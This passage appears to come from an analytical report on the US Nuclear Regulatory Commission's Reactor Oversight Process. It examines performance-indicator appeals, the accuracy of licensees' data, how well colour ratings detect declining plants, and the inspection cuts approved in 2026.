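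Licensees did not always win their appeals. In May 2005 the NRC posted decisions on five appeals about scrams with a loss of normal heat removal, and three of the five scrams counted. One of the three, at LaSalle in Illinois in April 2001, resembled a scram at Perry in Ohio. At both plants, the feedwater pumps had stopped because the water level in the reactor was too high. Perry's scram did not count because its operators had a special procedure for restarting the pumps quickly and had trained on it. LaSalle's operators had only the normal procedure, which included checks outside the control room.

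The NRC marked each of these decisions as not for future reference. But in a later appeal, the deciding official pointed to an almost identical case at Millstone. This is understandable, since deciding similar cases differently would bring back the inconsistency the indicators were supposed to remove.

Rulings like the one on Perry give licensees a reason to prepare better. In July 2006 jellyfish blocked the cooling water intake at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, and the operators cut one reactor to 40% power. The licensee argued that this was beyond its control, but the power cut counted because the plant had no specific procedure for predicting jellyfish and acting before they arrived. If the licensee wrote one, it could ask for an exemption next time. FitzPatrick in New York had already won an exemption for slushy lake ice because it had such procedures. A plant that watches for ice or jellyfish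 probably has fewer upsets, though a licensee can also write a procedure mainly to earn the exemption.

Joint definitions make it harder for a licensee to claim that it misunderstood a rule, or for the NRC to change one after an event. They also let the industry help decide how the NRC counts the industry's failures. Publishing the questions offers some protection, because anyone can read them and see which arguments were accepted.

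### False figures

Licensees report the indicators voluntarily, but the data fall under the NRC's general rule that information they give it must be complete and accurate. Deliberate misreporting can bring a fine. A licensee that discovers an error has to correct it, even if the cause was a wilful act. If the error changes an indicator's colour, the licensee should send a corrected report as soon as practical. Smaller corrections can wait until the next quarterly report.

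Most of the known errors in the indicators look unintentional. Some plants made substantial errors in the 1999 pilot, when the instructions were new. King reports that inspectors checking the indicators since 2000 have documented very few violations or findings. Most of those concerned how licensees validated and reported the data, and very few involved a change of colour that moved a plant in the Action Matrix. King does not say whether any were deliberate. Employees at Davis-Besse knowingly gave the NRC false information about the vessel head, which is a good reason to be suspicious of licensees' figures but does not prove that anyone falsified an indicator.

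The 86% fall in the yearly number of indicators above Green may not be a result of gaming. Scrams, which are hard to hide, have also become rarer. King found about half as many a year since 2020 as in the first five years of the process. Suppose that a reactor runs all year and its average falls from one scram a year to half a scram. If scrams occur at random, its chance of having four or more in a year falls from 1.9% to 0.18%, a drop of 91%. A modest improvement can therefore cause a very large fall in White results.

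Operators who hesitated to scram would also lower the count. However, accident sequence precursors fell by about 60% over 25 years too, which suggests that much of the improvement was real. That decline doesn't rule out gaming of figures that depend more on judgement, such as drill scores or the time of discovery.

### The end of routine verification

Until 2026, inspectors checked the indicators under a separate procedure, 71151, in the NRC's *Inspection Manual*. They compared the number of scrams in the indicator with the event reports that licensees have to file separately, and checked the number of critical hours. For power changes, they reviewed the licensee's own documents. A missing scram would have been easy to spot, but it would have been harder to tell whether someone had really discovered a fault the day before recording it.

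Other inspections also limit what a licensee could gain from a false figure. Inspectors follow up scrams and similar upsets individually, so leaving one out of the count would not hide it from the NRC. This check is weaker for indicators such as drill participation, where an inspector has to look at the licensee's records to detect a false figure.

In February 2026 King proposed ending procedure 71151, citing the small number of errors and inspectors' opinion that the work took more time than its importance to safety justified. The staff planned to move the important parts into other inspections and to check the emergency preparedness indicators every two years. The Commission approved the change on 25 March in a memorandum to King, as part of a wider cut in inspection. By September the NRC had marked the procedure "Reference Only" and made it optional for inspectors to check indicators during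 the hours set aside for following the plant's general condition. It kept another procedure for missing or wrong data, which it revised in *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-023* (2026).

The low number of errors does not show that the checks were unnecessary. Licensees may report accurately because they are honest and the data are simple, in which case the NRC loses little without the checks. But they may also take care because they know an inspector will look, and then errors will become more common once the checks stop. The error record would look the same in both cases until then. Few errors changed an indicator's colour, which is unsurprising because most indicators are well inside the Green band and even a large mistake would usually leave them there.

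In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell quoted an adage for new NRC inspectors, "expect what you inspect". He was writing about whether licensees fix the problems that inspectors find, but the adage applies equally to the figures licensees report. He voted for most of the package, including the changes to resident inspectors' procedures, but called the staff's decision to drop a full review of the indicators a missed opportunity.

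Honesty probably explains more than deterrence does for the scram and critical-hour figures, because other records would quickly expose a false number. Deterrence may matter more for drill scores and discovery times. The direction of past errors would help separate the two, since honest mistakes should make a plant look worse about as often as better, but King did not mention it in his stated reasons for ending the procedure. The NRC could also keep checking a few randomly chosen plants and see whether errors increase. Optional checks will be harder to interpret, because inspectors are likely to use them at plants they already doubt.

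## Does the process detect declining plants?

Judging how well the Reactor Oversight Process detects decline requires four measures. Hits are declining plants that turned White or worse, and misses are declining plants that stayed Green. False alarms are sound plants that turned White. Lead time is the interval between the first warning and serious trouble.

Testing whether the process detects declining plants requires a way to identify them without using the process's own colour ratings. If a plant counts as declining only once it reaches Column 4, the process will appear to have caught every decline, because bad colours put a plant there. Core damage would be an independent outcome, but it is too rare to use. The alternatives are accident sequence precursors, long shutdowns, INPO's unpublished scores and surveys of plant workers, but all have defects.

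### The first five years

GAO's 2006 review of the process used NRC data for 2001 to 2005.

| Measure | Result, 2001–2005 |
| --- | --- |
| Inspection findings | More than 4,000, of which 97% were Green |
| Findings greater than Green | 98 (86 White, 7 Yellow, 5 Red) |
| Indicator reports outside Green | 156 of more than 30,000, all White |
| Plants with extra oversight at some point | 79 of 103 |
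| Plants that reached Column 4 | 5 |

Most of the 79 plants got extra oversight because of one or two White results, which usually meant a single small inspection. Only about one in sixteen of them went on to Column 4. A White result is therefore a poor guide to which plants are in serious trouble, although the NRC meant it only to prompt a small follow-up inspection.

The indicators had the opposite problem. The NRC had set the thresholds so that about 5% of plants would be outside Green on each indicator, but only about 0.5% of indicator reports were. Forty-six plants never had an indicator outside Green, and four of the 15 indicators were Green at every plant for all five years. Industry officials took this as a sign of good performance, and several plant managers told GAO that they often act well before an indicator reaches its threshold. But GAO also learned of plants where inspectors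 later found problems in an area whose indicator was Green. At one plant, the indicator for the public warning system had always been Green, although the system did not always work properly.

GAO concluded that the process was logical, well structured and good at finding safety problems, but not effective enough at catching early signs of decline. Besides Davis-Besse, GAO described Salem and Hope Creek, neighbouring plants in New Jersey where the NRC confirmed problems with safety culture in 2004. The NRC decided that its ordinary procedures were inadequate for monitoring them, so it departed from the Action Matrix to add inspections. GAO did not count the declines that the process had missed, so its conclusion depends on a few cases, interviews and earlier reviews.

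GAO found one possible early sign of decline. Every plant that reached Column 4 had a substantive cross-cutting issue, the NRC's label for a recurring weakness, open before or during its time under increased oversight. Only the issues opened beforehand could have served as warnings, because the extra inspectors may have found the others.

### Plants that reached the fourth column

NRC's quarterly tables, starting with the *2Q/2000 ROP Action Matrix Summary*, list every reactor's column and show how three early cases developed. For later cases, a review of the first 40 quarters, to early 2010, gives the share of time each reactor spent outside Column 1.

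| Reactor | When it reached Column 4 | What its colours had shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indian Point 2, New York | Spring 2000 | Nothing, because the process had just begun |
| Cooper, Nebraska | Spring 2002 | Four White findings on emergency preparedness, the first in late 2000 |
| Oconee 1, South Carolina | Spring 2002 | Column 2 for a year, Column 3 for three quarters, then Column 2 again |
| Browns Ferry 1, Alabama | 2011 | Outside Column 1 in 6 of its 13 quarters to early 2010 |
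| Fort Calhoun, Nebraska | 2011 | Outside Column 1 in 19 of 40 quarters to early 2010 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, both units | 2015 | Unit 2 in Column 1 for all 40 quarters; a Yellow finding at each unit nine months before Column 4 |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | 2015 | In Column 1 for all 40 quarters; more than a year in Column 3 just before Column 4 |

The NRC issued a Red finding at Indian Point 2 after a steam generator tube failed and created a risk of releasing radioactive material. The plant stayed in Column 4 for nine quarters. GAO reports that inspectors conducting the largest supplemental inspection found weaknesses in design control, human performance, equipment, problem-solving and emergency preparedness. The Red finding thus led inspectors to much wider problems at the plant, but the process detected this decline only after the tube had failed.

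Cooper reflects better on the process. The old system had never put it on the watch list, despite its broken generators and manipulated tests. Under the new one, it began in Column 1, moved to Column 2 after its first White finding and then to Column 3 after a second. It reached Column 4 after five consecutive quarters with the same cornerstone degraded. The NRC had therefore publicly recorded increasing concern over about 18 months. All four findings were about emergency preparedness, so their colours did not directly show whether Cooper's equipment was getting worse.

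Oconee 1 shows how an incorrect indicator can delay a response. In August 2002 the licensee corrected the indicator for one of the plant's heat removal systems, and the corrected indicator had been White since early 2001. Combined with a White finding, this meant the reactor had been in Column 3 for five quarters, long enough to move it to Column 4. The NRC had listed it in Column 2 one quarter earlier. The agency did not think the full Column 4 response was justified and planned to treat the reactor as a Column 3 plant. By autumn it was back in Column 2. The case was either a detection more than a year late or a false alarm, depending on whether one trusts the Column 4 rating or the agency's judgement.

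Lead times measured this way are partly an artefact of the rules. A plant that entered Column 4 because its problems had persisted, as Cooper and Pilgrim did, must have had results worse than Green for over a year before that. The lead time also doesn't measure how long the plant had been deteriorating before its first White result.

### Years outside Column 1

*The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, which Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) in 2011, covers the first 40 quarters of the process. In an average quarter, 80 reactors were in Column 1, 17 in Column 2, four in Column 3 and two in Column 4. Ten reactors never left Column 1, while 20 spent at least 40% of the decade outside it. Oconee 1 spent the most time outside Column 1, at 67.5% of the decade. UCS considered it unacceptable that a reactor could operate for two-thirds of a decade with known deficiencies.

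The figures overstate how long deficiencies lasted, so they are a better measure of how often a reactor had them. Until 2023, a finding counted for at least four quarters, even if the licensee fixed the problem in a week. Four separate White findings over ten years could therefore keep a reactor out of Column 1 40% of the time.

Lochbaum later averaged each reactor's column from the end of 2000 to the end of 2023, so a reactor that was always in Column 1 scores 1.00. Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power, published the results in *Reactor Performance* (2024).

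| Reactor | Share of first 40 quarters outside Column 1 | Average column, 2000–2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LaSalle 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| South Texas 1 | 0% | 1.02 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One 2 | 0% | 1.49 |
| Pilgrim | 0% | 1.69 |
| All reactors | about 22% | 1.22 |
| Oconee 1 | 67.5% | 1.43 |
| Cooper | 65% | 1.57 |
| Perry | 55% | 1.72 |
| Point Beach 1 | 60% | 1.76 |
| Kewaunee | 60% | 1.76 |
| Fort Calhoun | 47.5% | 2.28 |

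The two sets of figures together provide a rough test of how well a good record predicts later performance. Five reactors reached Column 4 after the period covered by the UCS review: Browns Ferry 1, Fort Calhoun, Pilgrim and the two Arkansas units. Browns Ferry 1 and Fort Calhoun were among the 20 reactors with the worst records in the first decade, but Pilgrim and Arkansas Nuclear One 2 were among the ten with perfect records. Since Pilgrim averaged 1.00 until early 2010, its average over the remaining nine years must have been about 2.4.

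The other end of the list also changed. Oconee 1 had the worst record of the first decade, but its overall average implies that it spent most of the following years in Column 1. Ten years of colours were evidently a weak basis for forecasting the next ten. This is a limited criticism of the process, because managers and owners change over a decade and the NRC uses the colours to decide what to inspect next rather than to make long-range forecasts.

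UCS also asked whether the NRC fits the number of troubled plants to its supply of inspectors. Regions I, II and III each averaged six reactors outside Column 1, and Region IV averaged five. Lochbaum found these averages suspiciously similar. But the regions had broadly similar numbers of reactors, and the shares outside Column 1 were 23%, 19%, 25% and 24%, roughly as expected if plants got into trouble at similar rates in every region.

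Lochbaum's anecdotes are more troubling. NRC insiders told him that workers at a Midwest plant had repeatedly missed a fault in a vital component for nearly a year. The preliminary colour was Yellow, but managers issued a Green finding because they had no inspectors to spare. In another case, managers allegedly raised a Green finding to White because they suspected something was wrong at the plant and wanted more inspectors there. These accounts are second-hand and do not name the plants, and Lochbaum calls the evidence circumstantial. If they are true, some of the colours reflect what managers already believed, and a study that tested them against managers' opinions would overstate the colours' accuracy.

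### What a scram count can detect

Even with honest figures and enough inspectors, the indicators have a statistical limit. Suppose a reactor runs for 7,000 critical hours in a year and its scrams occur at random around a steady average. The indicator turns White above 3.0, so it takes four scrams. For an average of λ scrams, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of four or more as

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)

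The table shows the result for several averages, and what would happen if the NRC lowered the threshold to 2.0, so that three scrams were enough to exceed it.

| Average scrams in the period | Chance of White, threshold 3.0 | Chance of White, threshold 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 8% |
| 2 | 14% | 32% |
| 3 | 35% | 58% |
| 4 | 57% | 76% |
| 6 | 85% | 94% |

A reactor whose scram rate has doubled from one to two a year has only a one in seven chance of turning White in a given year. If the NRC checked the count once a year, the reactor would take about seven years, on average, to turn White. The NRC actually updates the count every quarter, which shortens this somewhat.

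White results are also hard to interpret. In a hypothetical group of 100 reactors, 90 are sound and average one scram a year, while ten have declined and average two. In a typical year, 1.4 of the declining reactors and 1.7 of the sound ones turn White, so more than half of the White results are false alarms and between eight and nine of the ten declining reactors go unnoticed. With the lower threshold, the NRC would catch about three of the ten but would also send inspectors to seven sound plants.

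Counting scrams over a longer period makes declining reactors easier to detect. If the NRC counted over 21,000 critical hours, about three years, and set the threshold at seven scrams, it would flag 39% of the reactors that averaged two a year and 3% of those that averaged one. But by then the decline would be three years old. Scrams have also become rarer, so a typical reactor may now average about half a scram a year. If its rate doubled, the present indicator would have a 2% chance of turning White.

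Other indicators may worsen at the same time as the scram rate. If a declining plant had five independent indicators, each as likely to turn White as the scram rate, the chance that at least one would do so in a year would be 54%, compared with 9% for a sound plant. Real plants seldom decline so evenly, and in the 1999 trials two indicators supplied most of the useful information. A single count of rare events cannot reveal a moderate decline quickly, whatever threshold the NRC chooses, so the process relies mostly on inspectors to detect one.

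### Precursors as an outside check

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme comes closer to measuring an independent outcome. Its analysts read the event reports that licensees have to file and estimate how close each event came to core damage. An equipment fault counts as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began.

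About 51% of the 74 events above the threshold were associated with a finding greater than Green (White, Yellow or Red). Analysts identified the rest independently. In 2016 the equivalent ten-year share with such findings was 69%.

The share of precursors that come from findings varies greatly from year to year. In its report for 2019, the NRC counted two precursors and no findings greater than Green that affected the risk of core damage. *Transmittal of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report* (Thaggard, 2021) lists seven more precursors, one of which also occurred in 2019. Analysts identified five of the seven independently. In 2024, eight of the ten precursors came from findings.

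A precursor without a coloured finding does not necessarily mean the process missed a declining plant, since storms and random failures do not lead to findings. At Sequoyah in Tennessee, a backup generator failed in 2023 and the NRC issued a preliminary finding greater than Green for both units. The agency later concluded that no performance deficiency had caused the failure. Precursor analysts still estimated that the broken generator had raised the probability of core damage by 1 × 10⁻⁵ at Unit 1 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ at Unit 2, both well above their threshold.

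The two systems are also not fully independent. The precursor programme usually uses the risk estimate from the significance determination process instead of making its own, so a White finding on reactor equipment is normally a precursor by definition. A better test would be whether reactors in Columns 2 to 4 have more independently identified precursors in the following year than reactors in Column 1, but Hunter's report does not break the numbers down by column.

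Its 2024 list allows a comparison at one site, the South Texas Project, which had had only one precursor before that year, in 1993. In 2024 it had three: an automatic scram at Unit 2 in May, a loss of grid power at Unit 1 in July, and a faulty relief valve at Unit 1 that analysts assumed had been out of order for a year. Unit 1 had spent the first decade of the process in Column 1, and its average column over 23 years was 1.02. Its colours had not indicated a problem, though three events at one site could also be bad luck.

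The list also shows that faults can stay hidden for months. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 involved broken or degraded equipment, and analysts estimated that each fault had lasted at least 92 days. Six of the eight involved emergency diesel generators. These generators were involved in 16 precursors in three years, equalling the highest total in the programme's history. The total number of precursors remained near a historical low during this time, so a good overall figure can conceal a growing problem with one kind of equipment.

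Hunter concludes that the NRC's oversight remains effective because precursors show no rising trend. The data fit that conclusion but cannot confirm it, since precursors would also stay rare if licensees ran their plants well for their own reasons. Two of the 74 precursors, both of which began with a loss of grid power, account for about 65% of the decade's total precursor risk. With so much of the risk in so few events, even a perfect method of identifying poorly run plants might have prevented only part of it.

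### Surveys of plant workers

Peer-reviewed work on the subject is scarce. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014), Morrow, Koves and Barnes, two of them from the NRC and one from INPO, compared plant workers' answers to a safety culture survey with the plants' records. They used 2,876 responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the country's nuclear plants. They correlated each site's average score with 11 measures, both for the same period and for a year later. The measures included unplanned scrams, complaints to the NRC, inspectors' tags for poor human performance, and the site's column in the Action Matrix.

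The researchers expected better culture to go with fewer problems, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.30, and reported statistically significant relationships with several of the measures. A correlation of 0.30 means the survey accounts for 9% of the variation between sites. With 63 sites, a correlation below about 0.25 would fail the usual test of significance, so the study was only just large enough to detect the correlations they expected. They also tested 22 hypotheses, of which one would be expected to pass by chance.

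The results suggest that the NRC's measures reflect something about how an organisation behaves, as the designers assumed in 1999 when they decided not to assess culture separately. They do not show that a White result predicts later trouble. The survey is more interesting as a possible early warning, but the Commission had told its staff in 2004 not to use surveys of licensees' employees and to rely on inspectors' observations and other information it already had.

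Earlier studies in other industries had mixed results. Morrow and colleagues describe one that followed workers for five years and found that their attitudes to safety predicted their behaviour, which predicted accidents in the following year, but the attitudes did not predict the accidents directly. Another found the expected pattern on offshore oil and gas installations, but its sample of 13 installations was too small to rule out chance.

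EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, tried to find leading indicators in plants' own data. Only one plant had data good enough for statistical analysis. Some candidate indicators differed significantly between the periods before two of that plant's maintenance shutdowns, one that went well and one that went badly. EPRI considered this support for leading indicators, but two shutdowns are too few to show whether the difference was related to the outcome.

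### The NRC's review of its own early warnings

The NRC assesses the process every year, mostly with measures of how it runs, such as whether inspectors finish on time, and with comments from staff and outsiders. In 2022 it asked a team to find out whether the safety culture changes made after Davis-Besse had worked. *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023) describes the team's study of data from 2007 to 2021, including worker complaints, inspection reports and the histories of individual plants.

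The team found that oversight of safety culture became more effective as a plant's rating got worse. In Column 4, NRC assessors were "highly effective" at identifying the weaknesses behind a decline. In Column 3, the assessments worked when the NRC used them. In Columns 1 and 2, inspectors could often identify licensees with a weak culture by tagging their findings, but in some cases the NRC had difficulty getting these licensees to act before their ratings fell.

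According to the team, the NRC widened this gap when it raised the threshold for Column 3 from two White results to three. NRC inspectors used to assess for themselves whether poor safety culture had contributed to two White results in one cornerstone. After the change, they mainly confirmed that the licensee had considered the question. The team found no sign that the staff had considered this effect when they set the new threshold. Safety culture concerns had since arisen at Column 2 plants, and the older procedure might have dealt with them better. Some NRC staff and managers disagreed, arguing that if three Whites was the right threshold for other kinds of extra oversight, it was also right for assessing safety culture.

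McKenna recommended letting the NRC evaluate safety culture itself at a Column 2 plant, training inspectors better, and broadening a procedure that covered only workers' willingness to raise concerns. One option was a safety culture assessment at every plant every two or three years, which the team estimated would take 60 to 80 inspection hours. Regional managers preferred a proposal with no extra inspection, under which NRC managers would discuss their concerns with the licensee after each quarterly review.

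The NRC staff's conclusion about Columns 1 and 2 is close to what GAO said in 2006. It carries more weight than the same criticism from outside the agency because the staff had more data and had reason to defend the programme.

### Inspection affects the results

It is hard to say how well the colours predict trouble because the NRC responds to them with extra inspection, which has two opposing effects.

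More inspection can produce more findings. A White result brings an extra inspection team, which may find further problems, and these can move the plant into a higher column even if it is no worse than other plants. The White result would then seem to have predicted a decline, when the extra inspection had only found existing problems. The reverse happened at Davis-Besse, where a good reputation led to fewer inspection hours and fewer findings, which helped maintain that reputation.

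Second, extra inspection may work. If a White result leads a licensee to fix its maintenance programme, the decline never happens and the result looks like a false alarm. UCS's main example of success is Palo Verde in Arizona. The owner at first dismissed the plant's poor results as isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies, but the additional inspections found several more problems of the same kind. As the plant moved into Columns 3 and 4, the owner replaced its senior managers, who had been defending its performance, with people who improved it. A simple count of accidents avoided could not distinguish Palo Verde from a plant that had never been in danger.

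Closures also complicate long-term comparisons. Of the six reactors with the worst averages in Lochbaum's list, three (Fort Calhoun, Kewaunee and Pilgrim) have closed permanently, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered.

One way to avoid these problems is to compare reactors just above and just below a threshold. A reactor with a scram rate of 3.1 is much like one with a rate of 2.9, but only the first gets a supplemental inspection. If the inspections help, reactors just above the threshold should do better over the next few years than those just below it. The NRC publishes the necessary data, but with only 156 White indicator reports in five years, many of them repeats for the same plant, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

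### Early enough for what?

The industry's argument for the process starts with the results. In the first year, about 75% of reactors were in Column 1. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports that at the end of 2019 every operating reactor was in Column 1, with every indicator Green. NEI credits licensees and INPO for much of this improvement but also says that the NRC's increasing inspections dealt with the outliers "well before public health and safety is impacted".

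That last claim has better support than the trend does, since a process that missed problems would also put every reactor in Column 1. There were still three precursors in 2019. In the NRC's favour, the plants it moved to Column 4 generally did have deep problems, such as those inspectors found at Indian Point 2, and it kept them under close inspection until the problems were fixed. None of them had a core damage accident. A White finding also leaves a good deal of safety margin, because an increase in core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year is only about 2% of an average plant's total.

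The opposing argument is that the process mostly responds to problems after they occur. The most important findings followed a failed tube at Indian Point and a collapsed lifting rig at Arkansas Nuclear One. At Davis-Besse the colour went straight from Green to Red, so there was never the room to respond that a White finding is supposed to leave. GAO found that the NRC took between 24 and more than 200 days to decide on a colour at the plants it studied. Inspectors also checked each indicator only once a year, so a disagreement over a licensee's figures could go unnoticed for that long.

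The evidence on broken equipment favours the process, which has regularly found serious faults and made licensees correct them while several other protections were still in place, although some of the faults had lasted for months. But the evidence favours the critics on organisational decline. The NRC's own reviewers found that its inspectors could often recognise a weak safety culture at a plant in Column 1 or 2, but had few means of making the licensee address it until the plant's results got worse.

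## Cuts to inspection since 2018 and the dispute over them

Counts of rare events are slow to reveal a gradual decline, so the NRC depends on its inspectors to notice one. Since 2018 the agency has been under pressure to inspect less. It made small changes at first, then cut baseline inspection by about two-fifths in 2026.

### The first round, 2018 to 2023

The industry asked for changes in 2018, and the NRC staff responded in June 2019 with a paper, SECY-19-0067. Power Technology reports that the paper would have removed or revised some assessment rules, changed the sample sizes and hours of several baseline inspections, and revised how the NRC rates emergency preparedness findings. One proposal would have ended the rule that a finding counts for at least four quarters. The staff said inspectors could then focus on "issues of greater safety significance". Members of Congress and of the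 Commission objected, and the staff later retracted the paper.

The Commission later approved parts of the proposal separately. It put engineering inspections on a four-year cycle from January 2023 and told the staff to evaluate the results when the first cycle ended. In February 2023 it approved changes to the emergency preparedness ratings, and in March it dropped the four-quarter minimum.

That March it also rejected a 2022 proposal to hold one team inspection every three years instead of every two. In this inspection, a team that includes people from outside the site examines how well the licensee finds and fixes its own problems. Inspectors also look at the corrective action program in their daily work, but even the 2022 paper said this was no substitute for a dedicated team. Three years later, the staff proposed to remove the team inspection from the baseline.

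### New orders and an abandoned plan

Congress returned to the subject in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which was meant to speed up the deployment of nuclear power. Section 507 required the NRC to report on how it could make oversight more efficient, including by matching inspection effort to safety significance. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, dated 23 May 2025, directed the agency to revise the process to respond to credible risks and impose fewer unnecessary burdens. NEI had sent its own list of proposed changes in October 2024, and the NRC staff found that nearly all of them matched suggestions from inside the agency.

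The staff made the first cut themselves on 1 July 2025, when they told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each inspection procedure's range. Inspectors had normally aimed for a number between the minimum and maximum. The 2026 changes then lowered the range for fire protection from 16–24 samples to 12–20. If the old target was the middle of the range, the two cuts reduced the expected number of fire protection samples from 20 to 12. King called the second cut slight, and also noted that fires inside the plant contribute significantly to core damage frequency.

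In June 2025 the staff still planned to begin the main revision with the performance indicators. Licensees collect far more data than they did in 2000, so the NRC hoped to develop new indicators that would cover more of each cornerstone. It would then have reduced inspection in the areas they covered well. The program's designers had divided the work between indicators and inspectors in the same way in 1999.

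The plan to replace the whole set of indicators lasted only a few weeks. The NRC held workshops with the industry on 5 and 26 June, but by its July meeting NRC staff had turned to the inspections instead and moved the target date for major changes forward by a year, to January 2026. King explains that the staff no longer expected much benefit from replacing the whole set. The industry had told the staff that they could already see the plant data they needed to decide where to inspect. The NRC therefore cut inspection without the better indicators that were supposed to make up for the cuts. It also dropped the separate procedure for checking the existing indicators and moved the most important parts of that work into other inspections.

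The Commission approved a first package, SECY-25-0045, on 26 January 2026. It changed how White results count in the Action Matrix. It also simplified the tags that inspectors attach to findings to record weaknesses in how people work, replacing 23 tags with three broad areas.

In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, Crowell opposed both the new tags and ending the rule that several White results could move a plant to Column 3. The staff had pointed out that no plant had reached Column 3 that way since 2015, but Crowell thought this might mean the rule was working. He also wrote that a new baseline "cannot be solely cutting inspections" and that the staff should use data to show that the process would still catch declines as early as possible. The Commission's memorandum repeats the demand for data almost word for word but leaves out the warning about cutting inspections.

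### What the NRC removed, merged and kept

King sent the Commission the larger package, SECY-26-0014, in February 2026. The table shows yearly inspection hours at a typical two-reactor site under the old programme and his proposal.

| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | No separate inspections of flood protection, heat exchangers, maintenance or plant modifications; one engineering inspection in place of several |
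| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | Three yearly procedures every two years instead |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | Four procedures in place of seven, one of them entirely remote |
| Security | 287 | 149 | Two new procedures in place of eight; cybersecurity every three years |
| Problem-solving, events and indicators | 327 | 165 | No team inspection of problem-solving and no separate check of indicators |
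| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | |

The total falls by 38%. The staff kept all seven cornerstones, at least two resident inspectors at each site, and every subject on the original list. When they ended a procedure, they moved what they considered its most important parts into others. Inspectors will look at flood barriers, for instance, when they check equipment or prepare for bad weather. Several procedures hardly changed, including those for refuelling shutdowns and for deciding whether faulty equipment can still do its job. Under a separate paper on security, the NRC will eventually observe mock attacks that licensees conduct instead of running its own, according to a law firm's account of the votes, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

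One of the smaller cuts reduces the time for reviewing boric acid corrosion. King bases the cut on inspectors' survey answers and the industry's performance. The NRC had cancelled a little-used procedure for such corrosion six months before workers found the cavity at Davis-Besse. This time the review continues with fewer hours, and licensees now examine their vessel heads much more thoroughly, but in both cases the NRC treated a lack of recent trouble as a reason to inspect less.

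Resident inspectors lose about 232 hours of baseline work a year. King expects them to spend some of the freed time on engineering, security and emergency preparedness inspections that visiting specialists used to do, and to serve as a reserve for plants with problems. This should give the NRC more flexibility, but generalists would be doing some of the specialists' work.

### A higher bar for recording a problem

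The Commission also approved a new test of whether a deficiency is more than minor and so counts as a finding. Inspectors could previously consider what a problem might lead to, but the new screening questions generally require some actual impact on the plant. For backup equipment, this usually means that a component was inoperable or unavailable. For upsets, it means that the problem caused a scram or another significant disturbance, and a problem that only might have caused one is minor.

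If a maintenance procedure for a backup generator leaves out a step, the NRC treats the omission as a finding if the generator then fails a test, but as minor if an inspector notices it while the generator still works without any repair or workaround. The licensee has to correct the procedure either way, but the omission now leaves less of a public record when an inspector catches it before the generator fails.

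NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* gives the staff's reasons. The old questions depended on phrases the NRC had never defined, such as "potential to lead to a more significant safety concern", which inspectors with similar training could read differently. The Green category was also too broad, since it could include both a calculation error with no effect on a pump and a mistake that disabled the same pump. King adds that other federal agencies, including those for aviation and workplace safety, generally save formal enforcement for serious, wilful or repeated violations.

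The staff softened the test while writing it, after colleagues persuaded them to include some kinds of inoperable equipment that an earlier version would have left out. Inspectors can still record a minor problem as a finding, but only if headquarters agrees that it is new, keeps coming back, or greatly reduces a safety margin. Each inspection report will now list important problems that fell below the threshold, so that the next inspector can check the repairs. These provisions preserve some early warning.

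The new guidance took effect on 18 May 2026. For example, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a finding is Green if a licensee's mistake disables flood or earthquake protection equipment for more than a day but less than two weeks. If NRC staff disagree about a case, a review board considers it, and a headquarters director must approve the result. This should reduce the regional differences that GAO found in 2013.

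By reducing findings, the new screen will also reduce tags, which the NRC's own data suggest were useful. According to SECY-25-0045, plants where enough findings shared a theme were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have an accident sequence precursor. Since about 97% of findings are Green, most of this warning must have come from individually unimportant problems. Closer inspection of plants that the NRC already distrusted may explain part of the association, because it would produce more findings of every kind. Still, the association is some of the best evidence that the process can give early warning.

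The NRC had already made these warnings rarer in the mid-2010s, when it raised the number of findings needed for a theme from four to six. When the staff applied the old threshold to the data since 2015, they counted 89 themes, compared with six for the same kind of tag under the new threshold. About half of the 89 lasted for only one assessment period, so many may have been chance clusters. The staff accept that they will have to revise the threshold again because they now expect fewer findings.

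### Do the trends justify the cuts?

King's case for less inspection rests mainly on four trends.

| Measure | Periods compared | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accident sequence precursors per year | 2000 to 2024 | About 60% |
| Scrams per year | First five years of the process, and years since 2020 | About half |
| Findings greater than Green per year | 2000–2014 and 2015–2024 | About 70% |
| Indicators greater than Green per year | 2000–2014 and 2015–2024 | 86% |

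Plant closures explain little of this. Thirteen reactors closed and four started or restarted over the period, but King got essentially the same results per reactor. The scram count is especially hard to dispute, although it rose slightly toward 2024. The average American plant is very probably less likely to have an accident than it was in 2000.

However, the four measures overlap. Every indicator outside Green since 2015 involved a scram or similar disturbance, so the last row of the table mostly repeats the second. The last row also exaggerates the improvement, because the NRC has kept thresholds based largely on the plants of the 1990s. With a fixed threshold, even a modest fall in scrams greatly reduces the number of White results. Findings greater than Green and precursors overlap too, since about half of recent precursors came from such findings.

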